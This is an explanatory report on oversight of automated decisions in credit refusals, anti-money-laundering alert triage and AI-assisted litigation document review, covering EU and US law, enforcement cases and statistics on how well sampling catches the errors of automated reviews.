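A company can no longer refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. To protect one, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret of the company or a third party, but the court held that EU law does not permit such a rule. The mention of third parties matters in longer chains because the secret a lender withholds may be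 its vendor's.

The procedure gave the applicant less protection in practice than its written rules provide. The Austrian woman won a final order against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the order, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing further. More than five years after the order, the courts were still working out what she should receive, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long.

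### The American refusal letter

In the United States, an applicant can get an explanation without starting a dispute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B require a lender to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

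The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with repayment is obscure. If the lender used an automatic bar, it must name the fact that triggered it. But it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may simply mention "length of residence".

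The CFPB commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If the lender refuses an applicant on the score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the scored factors. If she passes the scoring but an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score falls into a grey band and an employee decides to refuse her, the letter must give reasons from both. An operations team that handles the grey band therefore has to record what its staff considered, or whoever writes the letter will have to make up the staff's reasons.

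Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. The two can produce different answers. Suppose the nurse's 70 points break down as follows:

| Factor | Nurse | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
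|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 22 | 25 | 34 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 38 | 33 | 35 |

Her largest shortfall is eight points for length of residence when she is compared with people who barely passed, and twelve points for payment history when she is compared with all applicants. Only the second comparison leads her directly to the false phone bill. A lender whose model has three factors would probably list both shortfalls. But according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful, so if the model has dozens of factors, the one she needs might not make the list.

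A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (text on GovInfo), covers the bureau's part. It requires the lender to name the bureau, tell the applicant about her right to a free copy of her report, and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the European court treated a decisive score as the bureau's own decision. Under the CFPB commentary, an American lender can't satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors behind a bureau's score.

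A lender can still shift some of the risk when another company delivers the letter, as may happen when a car dealer sends one application to several lenders. The lender is not liable for that company's mistake if it supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent such violations. The applicant may still get the wrong reason.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

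Two years of deregulation have left lenders' duty to give reasons in place but removed much of the federal support for it. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal letters that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. One said that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons, and the other warned them against relying on the checklist in the sample forms. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". The practical effect on refusal letters is modest, since the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons whatever kind of model a lender uses.

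The change to discrimination law is more fundamental. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* does not list refusal letters among the changes. The rule took effect on 21 July, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. KPMG (2026) points out that other federal statutes and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged.

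These two parts of the law used to complement each other. A refusal letter concerns one person, so if a model marks down graduates of certain colleges, every letter may be accurate without showing that Black applicants did worse as a group. Someone has to compare thousands of outcomes to see that, and the federal agency no longer does so under ECOA.

### Earnest and the missing reasons

Massachusetts did make such a comparison. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The account that follows is the state's, and no court has tested it.

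According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate until September 2017. This federal figure measures how often a particular college's former students default, so it reflects other people's behaviour rather than the applicant's. The state alleged that using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card before assessing their ability to repay.

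Human review was no safeguard. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters overrode the model at their own discretion, on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that her score didn't support. Earnest had no established way of recording these choices. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate earlier decisions. If so, the underwriters' inconsistencies would have become part of that model.

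The refusal letters went wrong because employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, omitted factors the models used, including the college default rate. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. A copy of the Federal Reserve's parallel regulation on CustomsMobile explicitly prohibits this, stating that checking the "closest identifiable factor" on a form does not meet the duty. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to work out the reason for the lending model's refusal without being able to see it.

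All this allegedly happened within one company that had access to its own models. A lender that rents its model would have a harder time, because the employee using the drop-down menu would have to explain another company's software.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and automatic bars every year for unfair outcomes, use interpretable models for lending, and be able to check the accuracy of each reason in each letter. It must also record the data behind every application, the model's prediction and how Earnest used that prediction, and document its underwriters' decisions for at least four years. It must stop using the college default rate and the green card rule. Part of the state's case relied on disparate impact under ECOA, which the 2026 federal rule now rejects. Another state bringing the same case today would do better to base it on its own consumer protection and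 discrimination laws.

### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the nurse's case, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

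Providers have to manage the system's risks, check its training data for quality and possible biases, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also supply instructions that let a deployer interpret the output, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about its use. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a deployer must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

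These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments of that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will generally not apply to systems already on the market by then unless the design later changes significantly, so an applicant could still be scored by an old model for some years afterwards.

The Act's most useful addition for borrowers is Article 86, which gives them a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are automated in substance, whereas Article 86 can apply when an employee made the final choice using a score. Article 86 is harder to apply to the SCHUFA arrangement, in which the bureau runs the system and sells only the result. The bureau is clearly the provider, but the lender can argue that it is not a deployer because it uses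 a number and not an AI system.

### What a refused applicant can find out

No single company has all three facts the nurse needs. The bureau has a record of the phone bill, the vendor can calculate that the bill lowered her score by eight points, and the lender has a record that she missed the cut-off by five.

| Company | What she can get in the EU | What she can get in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau | Her data and a correction, plus an explanation of its score if the lender draws strongly on it | A free report and a way to dispute the entry, but not the reasons for the refusal |
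| Model vendor | An explanation if it is a controller; otherwise she must ask the lender | Usually nothing directly |
| Lender | The procedure and principles behind the refusal, possibly including what would have changed it | The principal reasons, without the points or the cut-off |

She would probably find the error sooner under the American system. The letter arrives within weeks, names the bureau and should mention her payment history, so she can order the report and find the bill. European law entitles her to know more, including whether the bill changed the outcome, but she may have to ask several companies and argue about which of them is responsible. Neither system reliably helps if the lender doesn't understand the model. A lender can promise an accurate reason only if its contract gives it the vendor's factor-by-factor results for each applicant.

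Correcting the file does not undo the refusal. Once the bureau deletes the phone bill, a European lender that relied on the contract or consent exception must let the nurse contest the decision and have a person review it. An American lender has no such duty under ECOA, so she would have to apply again, and she could be refused if the lender had raised its cut-off in the meantime.

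## Money-laundering alerts and who may close them

Banks must monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income, and report their suspicions to the authorities. A bank that reports a customer generally may not tell her, whereas a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant an explanation. Her case also goes through more stages than a loan application, and at most of them the usual decision is to do nothing.

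### From alert to report

Suppose a woman who runs a small travel agency books a hotel abroad for a wedding party. Over four days the guests pay €42,000 into the agency's account, and on the fifth she sends €39,000 to the hotel. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert whenever more than 80% of a week's income leaves an account in a single foreign payment. Launderers often move money this way so that it is gone before anyone can freeze it, but travel agents also do it to pay for bookings.

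An AI agent gathers the records that an employee used to look up one by one, such as the account-opening file, earlier alerts, the company register and news reports. It summarises them and proposes closing or escalating the alert. A first-level analyst, often offshore, accepts or changes the proposal. If she escalates the case, a second-level investigator looks further and may ask the agency for invoices. The investigator closes the case or recommends a report to the financial intelligence unit, the national body that collects such reports. The bank may also restrict or close the account.

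If the bank wrongly escalates the alert, it wastes an investigator's time and the agency may lose its account. Wrongly closing an alert is harder to notice. A launderer will not complain that an alert was closed, as a borrower might about a refused loan, so the bank learns of the mistake only if it looks for it or hears from the police.

### What banks report about false alarms

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, describes a global bank's AI system in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). The system monitors over a billion transactions a month. The bank cut false positives by 60%, detected two to four times as much suspicious activity and roughly halved the time investigations took. It filed more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports worldwide in 2025.

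HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* gives the same figures for false positives and detection, and attributes them to a system of the same name, Dynamic Risk Assessment, which HSBC developed with Google. The HKMA does not name its bank, but the two accounts almost certainly describe the same results, so neither confirms the other.

Neither account gives the number of alerts before the change, which makes the 60% reduction hard to interpret. Suppose a bank had 10,000 alerts, of which 200 were truly suspicious. Cutting the 9,800 false alarms by 60% leaves 3,920. If the new system also finds twice as many suspicious cases, the bank has 4,320 alerts, and 91% of them are still false. That would be a large improvement, but an analyst would still close about nine in ten alerts, and that kind of work encourages rubber-stamping.

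Two other banks in the HKMA report changed different parts of the process. A regional bank kept its old rules but used machine learning to rank the alerts and another model to score each customer's overall risk from 0 to 1. A digital bank compared the photographs that applicants submitted and found the same unknown person, or the same room, in pictures from supposedly unrelated customers. It turned such applicants away, which reduced its later monitoring alerts by 25%. But a bank that refuses more applicants will have fewer alerts whether or not the refusals were right, so this figure doesn't measure how many honest people the bank rejected.

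None of these results shows how many alerts AI closes without a person. The HKMA also charts banks' plans to use AI in alert triage up to 2027, but triage can mean ranking, summarising or closing alerts.

### Checking the alerts that AI has closed

Suppose that a competent investigator with the full file would report 200 of the same 10,000 alerts as suspicious. An AI agent closes 8,000 alerts, including ten of the suspicious ones, and sends the other 2,000 to analysts. More than 99.8% of its closures are correct, and the share of suspicious cases among the alerts analysts see rises from 2% to 9.5%, but the agent has missed one suspicious case in twenty.

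The bank then has someone recheck a random 5% of the closed alerts, or 400. On average, the sample contains 0.5 of the ten misses. The chance that it contains none is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the recheck will usually find no misses even though the system missed some. If the checker recognises only half of the misses she sees, the chance of finding none rises to 78%.

After rechecking 400 closed alerts and finding nothing suspicious, the bank can be 95% confident only that the AI missed fewer than about 60 suspicious cases. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten misses, it would have to recheck about 2,070 closed alerts, which is more than the AI sent to the analysts.

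The bank can learn more from the same number of checks. If it processes this many alerts every month, a year of samples will contain six misses on average, and staff can look for what they have in common, provided the model has not changed in that time. The bank can also check doubtful closures more often. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 1,000 closed alerts that came closest to escalation. Checking 300 of those and 100 of the other 7,000 would find 2.4 misses on average instead of 0.5. Some checks should remain random, because a targeted sample will rarely include a launderer whom the model scored very low.

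Analysts also miss cases. If they would have missed 20 suspicious alerts when reviewing all 10,000, the AI has halved the misses at this stage. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take them about 1,670 hours. In roughly the same time, they could spend 40 minutes on each of the 2,000 escalated alerts and 400 rechecks. The bank could instead keep to ten minutes and cut the work by three-quarters, which would save more money but wouldn't help analysts recognise the 190 suspicious cases that reach them.

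In June 2026, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines that cover automated closing of alerts. According to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, the draft would allow it only when automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk. All ten missed cases would meet this condition, because the analysis found nothing wrong with them. To catch warning signs that the system fails to recognise, a bank would have to rely on the draft's separate requirement to test its monitoring regularly.

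AMLA's draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring called for human oversight of advanced tools "where appropriate" (A&O Shearman, *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*), so they did not require a person for every alert closure. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026. Banks will have to follow the final wording where it differs from the draft.

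### What EU law reserves for the bank

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is meant to replace rules that member states had applied inconsistently. It takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). Two of the regulation's articles largely determine how a bank may divide the work on an alert.

Under the European Union's *Article 18 Outsourcing* (2024), a bank may outsource anti-money-laundering tasks if it notifies its supervisor beforehand, but it remains fully liable for anything the contractor does or fails to do. The bank must be able to show the supervisor that it understands the contractor's methods and the reasons for them. It must also check regularly that the contractor follows the bank's policies, and ensure that any sub-contractor applies them too.

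Article 18 bars banks from outsourcing six tasks. A bank must itself:

- propose and approve the risk assessment for its whole business;
- approve its internal policies, procedures and controls;
- decide each customer's risk profile;
- decide whether to take on a customer or carry out a one-off transaction for someone;
- report suspicions to the financial intelligence unit;
- approve the criteria for detecting suspicious activity.

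A regulated company may pass the reporting to another regulated company in its group, but only one in the same member state. Some investment funds have wider exceptions.

Closing an alert is not on the list. A contractor abroad could therefore apparently close the travel agency's alert, but neither it nor the bank's own captive centre in another country could file a report about the agency. The regulation thus keeps the decision to report within the bank but lets a contractor decide that there is nothing to report. A supervisor might interpret "reporting" to include deciding whether to report, in which case the bank would have to decide at least the serious cases itself. AMLA must issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027, which could settle the point.

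A bank can't outsource to a provider in a non-EU country that the EU has identified as high-risk unless the provider belongs to the bank's group, the group applies rules equivalent to the EU's, and the home supervisor oversees compliance with those rules across the group. For providers in other countries, only the general conditions apply.

The second article, the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), covers decisions made by AI or other automated means. The system may use only data that the bank collected through the customer checks required by the regulation. The article also requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that decisions are accurate and appropriate when a bank accepts, refuses or keeps a customer, carries out or refuses a one-off transaction, or increases or reduces its checks on a customer.

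| Step | May the bank outsource it? | Must a person intervene if AI decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the detection criteria | No | Not listed |
| Gathering records | Yes | Not listed |
| Closing an alert | Apparently yes | Probably not |
| Setting the customer's risk profile | No | Yes, if it changes the level of checks |
| Filing a suspicion report | Only within the group and member state | Not listed |
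| Closing the account | Apparently yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether a person must intervene when an AI closes an alert, because a bank that closes one is, in effect, keeping the customer. If that counts as a decision to "maintain" the relationship, a person would have to intervene in all 8,000 of the AI's closures. AMLA's draft would have allowed some automated closing, which suggests that AMLA does not read the article so broadly.

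The importer's blocked payment in the earlier example is probably not covered either, even if the bank had suspected laundering. The article mentions only "occasional" transactions, those for people with no continuing relationship with the bank. An existing customer therefore has more protection when AI proposes closing her account than when it proposes stopping a payment, even an important one.

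### Whether buying a model outsources the decision

Article 18 applies to tasks that a bank outsources to a service provider. A bank can buy AI without outsourcing a task if it runs licensed software on its own systems, approves the detection criteria and chooses the threshold. The global bank in the HKMA report was close to this position. It supplied its own records and expertise to train the system, which runs in the bank's own part of the cloud. But if a vendor's staff or AI agent closes alerts on the bank's behalf, the vendor is plainly performing an outsourced task, and the bank must notify its supervisor.

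A vendor that hosts a model and sends the bank a risk score for each customer is harder to classify. If the bank's software automatically turns every score above 80 into a "high risk" profile, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the vendor has in substance decided the risk profile, which Article 18 forbids. But that case was about data protection, and no court has yet applied its reasoning to this regulation. A bank could reply that its staff made the decision when they approved the threshold.

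A supervisor could test that reply by asking the bank to explain why a score of 80 means high risk, give an example of a score it has rejected, and show that it can change the threshold without the vendor's permission. If the bank can do all three, it has a good argument that it bought only information. Even then, using the score automatically could breach Article 76, because the risk profile affects how closely the bank must check the customer.

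Banks and vendors also disagree about how much a buyer must know. AMLA's draft required firms to get enough information from vendors to oversee, challenge and explain their tools, but not to understand every technical detail. In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, a trade body whose members include PayPal, Revolut and Wise, asked AMLA to confirm that firms don't need source code, model parameters or training data. Firms would still have to understand a tool's role, main assumptions and limitations.

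This is reasonable for source code, which would tell an analyst little about why the travel agency triggered an alert. Training data is different, because a model trained on past suspicion reports can inherit the investigators' biases. A bank can do without the records if the vendor tells it where they came from and lets it test the model's results for different kinds of customers. Without either, the bank would struggle to show that it understands the tool's limitations.

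### Canaccord's unread reports

Two enforcement cases show how review can fail without any AI. In March 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, imposed an $80 million penalty on the New York broker Canaccord Genuity. The firm was among the five largest dealers in cheap shares traded outside the main exchanges, whose prices fraudsters often manipulate. It admitted the facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

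Canaccord's software produced more than 100 different surveillance reports, many of them daily. Until late 2021, only four employees reviewed them, and all four had other duties. Some important reports went unread for up to four years. One employee gave up on a daily report about sham trades because it ran to more than 50 pages and nobody had explained what to look for.

Another report could contain 50,000 lines a day. To keep the work manageable, the employee responsible kept only trades of more than a million shares that also made up over half of that day's market volume, without considering whether this filter removed the suspicious trades. It would have missed someone manipulating a price with 900,000 shares. Market volume data was also sometimes missing, which made the second condition impossible to apply.

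When FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, asked for proof of the reviews, one employee falsified nearly 400 documents. Another falsified records and backdated policies. Many of the reports had led to no escalations for years, and neither the head of trading compliance nor the officer responsible for the whole programme asked why. Annual independent tests also failed to detect the problem. According to FinCEN, Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports.

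Even careful review did not always lead to a report. In August 2019 Canaccord's head of trading compliance recommended reporting trades in Blue Eagle Lithium, whose shares the US securities regulator had recently suspended, but the firm never filed the report. Prosecutors later charged several people over an alleged scheme to inflate the share price and sell to unsuspecting investors.

AI could have read the 50,000 lines, but that would not necessarily have solved the underlying problem. A bank that sets its AI to close the alerts its small team can't handle is doing what the Canaccord employee did with the filter. Years without an escalation would be just as suspicious if AI reviewed the alerts.

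Canaccord dismissed the two employees who had falsified records, but the firm bore the penalty. It owed the Treasury $35 million after subtracting a suspended portion and credits for payments to two other regulators. FinCEN kept the right to pursue individuals, including directors and officers.

### Interactive Brokers' reviewers abroad

In the second case, the FCA fined the London broker Interactive Brokers (UK) £1,049,412 in 2018 for failures in 2014 and early 2015. The case concerned insider dealing rather than money laundering, but the chain of review was similar. Software produced about 50 surveillance reports for the whole group, compliance staff at an American sister company reviewed them, and the London firm decided whether to report anything they escalated.

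According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), London contributed too little to the design of the reports and never tested whether they caught suspicious trades by its clients. Several reports listed only the 40 largest profits or losses worldwide, so they could miss a highly suspicious trade by a British client. London also didn't train all the American reviewers in UK law, and it didn't check the quality of their decisions because it thought this would duplicate the work of experts. Reviewers had to make notes only when they thought a case needed further action, so London would often have had no notes to check.

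The FCA identified three trades that the firm should have reported. In each, a client made an unusually large profit, between about £440,000 and just over £1 million, by buying shortly before good news about a company. Two never appeared in any surveillance report. The third did, but the American reviewer closed the case, noting that the rise in the share price explained the profit. The rise did not explain why the client had bought just before the announcement.

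The FCA visited the firm in December 2014, and the number of escalations then rose sharply:

| Period | Cases escalated to London | Identified as possible insider dealing | Insider-dealing reports to the FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2014 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| January–May 2015 | 15 | 13 | 12 |

The increase probably came from staff recognising or escalating cases they would previously have closed, since insider dealing among the firm's clients is unlikely to have risen this much in a few months. The figures don't show that distance caused the earlier failure, because an untrained team in London with the same reports might have missed as much.

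The case weakens the assumption that a group's own staff are easier to supervise than a contractor's. London could have trained the American reviewers and asked for notes, but it trusted them because they were colleagues and supposed experts. Even a perfect recheck of closed alerts would have found only one of the three trades, because the other two never produced an alert. Article 18 forbids banks to outsource the approval of detection criteria, which at least makes someone at the bank responsible for what triggers an alert.

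### Secrecy and closed accounts

Suppose the analyst escalates the travel agency's alert, and the bank files a report and then decides to close the account. The owner receives a letter that gives no reason. Laws against "tipping off" generally prohibit banks from telling customers about a report, because a real launderer could use the warning to move the money or destroy evidence.

This secrecy also affects customers whom the bank has not reported. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers could infer a report from its silence, so the bank's safest policy is to say little to anyone. The owner can't tell whether the bank suspects her of a crime, has lost one of her documents or finds small travel agencies unprofitable.

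Article 76 gives customers a right to an explanation of an automated decision and a chance to challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion. On a narrow reading, the bank must hide the report but still explain the closure as far as it can. On a broad reading, the exception covers any closure that resulted from the same suspicion. A bank that fears breaking the secrecy rules will prefer the broad reading, which leaves the owner without an explanation when the accusation is most serious. She might easily clear this up with 30 wedding invitations and a hotel invoice, but she doesn't know that anyone needs to see them.

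Human intervention is more important here because the customer can't correct a mistake herself. If the AI's summary omits that she runs a travel agency, and both the analyst and the investigator rely on it, nobody outside the bank can notice. An investigator can ask a customer for invoices during ordinary checks without mentioning a report, and should usually do so before the bank closes an account.

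Account closures can be common after AI scoring. At one large bank in the HKMA report, a machine-learning model moved a group of customers from medium to high risk. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and ended its relationship with 40%, though it is unclear whether that means 40% of the whole group or only of those investigated. The exits may reflect good detection, but they were the bank's own decisions and don't prove that the customers were criminals.

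Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, told AMLA that its draft paid no attention to preventing such harm. It cited serious abuses in the Netherlands and criticism from the country's human rights institute and others. It also wanted a ban on automated crime detection, which would be hard to reconcile with monitoring a billion transactions a month. Its complaint about harm is stronger, because a bank that counts missed launderers but not wrongly closed accounts will see only the benefits of closing more accounts.

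An outside body could help if it had the power to read the bank's file in confidence. The Court of Justice chose a similar solution for trade secrets in credit scoring, where an authority or court examines what the applicant can't see. If a bank closed an account, the body could check whether the investigator considered the invoices and order the bank to look again, though it could not always tell the owner what it found.

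Her account may also stay restricted for a long time. AMLA's draft allowed firms to suspend transactions temporarily when a customer had not supplied updated information. The Electronic Money Association warned that the draft set no maximum period and could lead to prolonged restrictions. It asked for timeframes that depend on the risk and the missing information. These would suit firms better than a fixed limit, but the agency still would not know when it could pay the hotel.

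## Document review in litigation when AI makes the first call

A bank generally wants its analysts to find money launderers, but a party searching its own files in a lawsuit may hope to find nothing, because it has to give the results to its opponent. American lawyers call this pretrial exchange of evidence "discovery". Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand documents that bear on a claim or defence, as long as they aren't privileged and the effort is proportionate to the case. A document that answers such a demand is "responsive". The party that holds the files decides which ones qualify, and its opponent normally never sees the rest.

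### Contract reviewers and the lawyer who supervises them

Until the 1990s, teams of lawyers read paper files in warehouses. Email multiplied the volume, and law firms passed the first reading to contract reviewers, who often worked for an outside company in another country. The firm wrote a protocol that explained the case and the opponent's requests. The reviewers marked each document as responsive or not and flagged anything that looked privileged. More senior lawyers checked some of these decisions, a vendor prepared the final set, and the supervising lawyer signed for it.

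Document review is expensive. In their guide to checking document reviews, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a Kansas case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each (Journal of Technology Law & Policy, *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference*, 2026).

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states follow in some form, said in Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008) that lawyers may outsource legal work, including abroad, but remain responsible for its competence and must supervise the people who do it. The ABA suggested that lawyers check these people's references and perhaps visit their premises. If the work is done in another country, lawyers should also consider how that country trains and disciplines its own lawyers and how well its courts protect confidential material. They generally need the client's informed consent too, because the contractor's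 staff will see the client's confidential information.

The ABA extended the same supervision rules to generative AI in a 2024 opinion. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), lawyers must understand a tool's risks and verify its output to an appropriate degree. The same lawyer is therefore responsible whether a contractor or a model reads the documents, but supervising a model is quite different from supervising a contractor. She can interview a contractor, and a contractor puzzled by an instruction can ask her about it, whereas a model will apply a badly worded instruction to every document in the collection.

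A client may not know that a model is involved. Bloomberg Law's *The AI Black Box in Legal Subcontracting* (2025) warns that clients lose control over their data when law firms hire outside vendors, and that a vendor's use of AI adds to the risk.

### From ranking documents to deciding on them

Predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review (TAR), began to change this chain more than a decade ago. In its first version, lawyers mark a "seed set" of documents as responsive or not, and the software uses these examples to rank the rest. The lawyers compare its predictions with their own decisions on a separate set, add examples until the two agree well enough, and choose a cut-off. People read only the documents above the cut-off. In a later version, the software keeps learning from each decision and moves the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. Reviewers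 stop when they find almost no more responsive documents.

Generative review needs no examples. A lawyer writes a prompt that resembles the old protocol for contract reviewers, and a language model applies it to the text of each document. Relativity's aiR for Review, a widely used tool of this kind, returns a score, an explanation and quotations from the document. It also produces an argument against its own answer, as *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes.

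| Method | What the lawyers supply | Who decides what is responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review | A written protocol | A person, for every document |
| Predictive coding | Examples they have marked | Usually a person for high-ranked documents, and the software for the rest |
| Generative review | A written prompt | Potentially the model for every document, with people checking samples |

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that parties have long excluded documents that nobody had read because predictive coding software ranked them low. Generative review is therefore a less sharp break than Berman and colleagues suggest when they emphasise that predictive coding still assumed a lawyer at the centre, whereas a generative tool can replace the first-level reviewer. But predictive coding learned from thousands of lawyers'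 decisions, some of which an opponent could ask to see, while a generative review may leave only a prompt and a few samples.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review found, and precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. Elusion is the share of the documents it rejected, which lawyers call the null set, that are relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a 2018 dispute in Illinois, the court explained that a party can estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set.

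If a review finds *F* relevant documents and rejects *N* documents with an elusion rate of *e*, its recall is:

*F* / (*F* + *eN*)

Suppose a company's review finds 40,000 relevant documents and rejects 800,000 others. If 1% of the rejected documents are relevant (the elusion rate), the review has missed 8,000, so its recall is 40,000 out of 48,000, or 83%.

The company can only estimate the true elusion rate, however. If its lawyers read 1,500 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones, their best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.5%. The review could therefore have missed 4,000 to 12,000 documents, which would put its recall between about 77% and 91%. A more exact calculation gives a range of about 75% to 90%. Lawyers commonly accept recall of 70–75%, so this review would pass either way.

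Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low, if relevant documents are rare. In July 2026, the parties in a California case, James v. Cerebras Systems, agreed on a maximum elusion rate of 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the example above, a 3% rate would mean 24,000 missed documents and a recall of 62.5%. If the company had found 400,000 relevant documents and rejected 400,000, the same rate would mean a recall of 97%.

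The sample also misses errors that occur before the model processes any documents. Many parties first discard every document that contains none of their search terms. If the terms keep 80% of the relevant documents and the model finds 84% of those, overall recall is 67%, although tests of the model alone would show 84%.

The people who read the sample can introduce another error. If they interpret the opponent's request as narrowly as the lawyer who wrote the prompt, they will mark the same relevant documents as correctly rejected, and the elusion rate will be misleadingly low. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that these readers judge each document without knowing how the original review classified it. This reduces the temptation to agree with that review but doesn't correct a narrow interpretation that everyone shares.

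### A field study of generative review

Good evidence on real cases is scarce. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) tested aiR on a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. All four are lawyers at Redgrave, a firm that specialises in this work.

They excluded about 6% of the documents because the tool could not process them, usually for lack of readable text. They based their prompt on the original reviewers' protocol and revised it after two trials on 50 documents each, because the tool had relied too heavily on certain industry terms. They then ran it on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files, which took about 35 minutes. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the sample between them and judged every document afresh. They found 559 responsive documents:

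| The tool's answer | Documents | Responsive according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

When only the first row counted as found, recall was 83.9% and precision was 84.7%. Including the borderline documents raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%.

The tool failed to select 90 responsive documents. Of these, 78 were among the 384 documents that were borderline or had produced an error, so a person would have known to check them. If people had read all 384, which made up 24% of the sample, and judged them perfectly, recall would have reached about 98%. Real reviewers would do worse, but reading these documents is a much better use of their time than checking random approvals.

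The precision figure may not hold in other cases, because about 35% of this sample was responsive, which is a high share. At the same error rates, precision would be about 53% in a collection where only 10% of documents are responsive, so nearly half the selected documents would be irrelevant.

The tool also did worse on questions that depended on more than the text. When Keeling and colleagues used it to find documents on an issue limited to 2023, it picked 93, only 17 of them correctly, because it had no access to the files' dates. It also failed on a set of industry workpapers whose extracted text didn't show which checklist boxes were ticked, and the researchers dropped that set after a first trial. The model behind the tool dated from May 2024, so current models may be better at reading difficult text, but they would still lack the files' dates unless the software supplied them.

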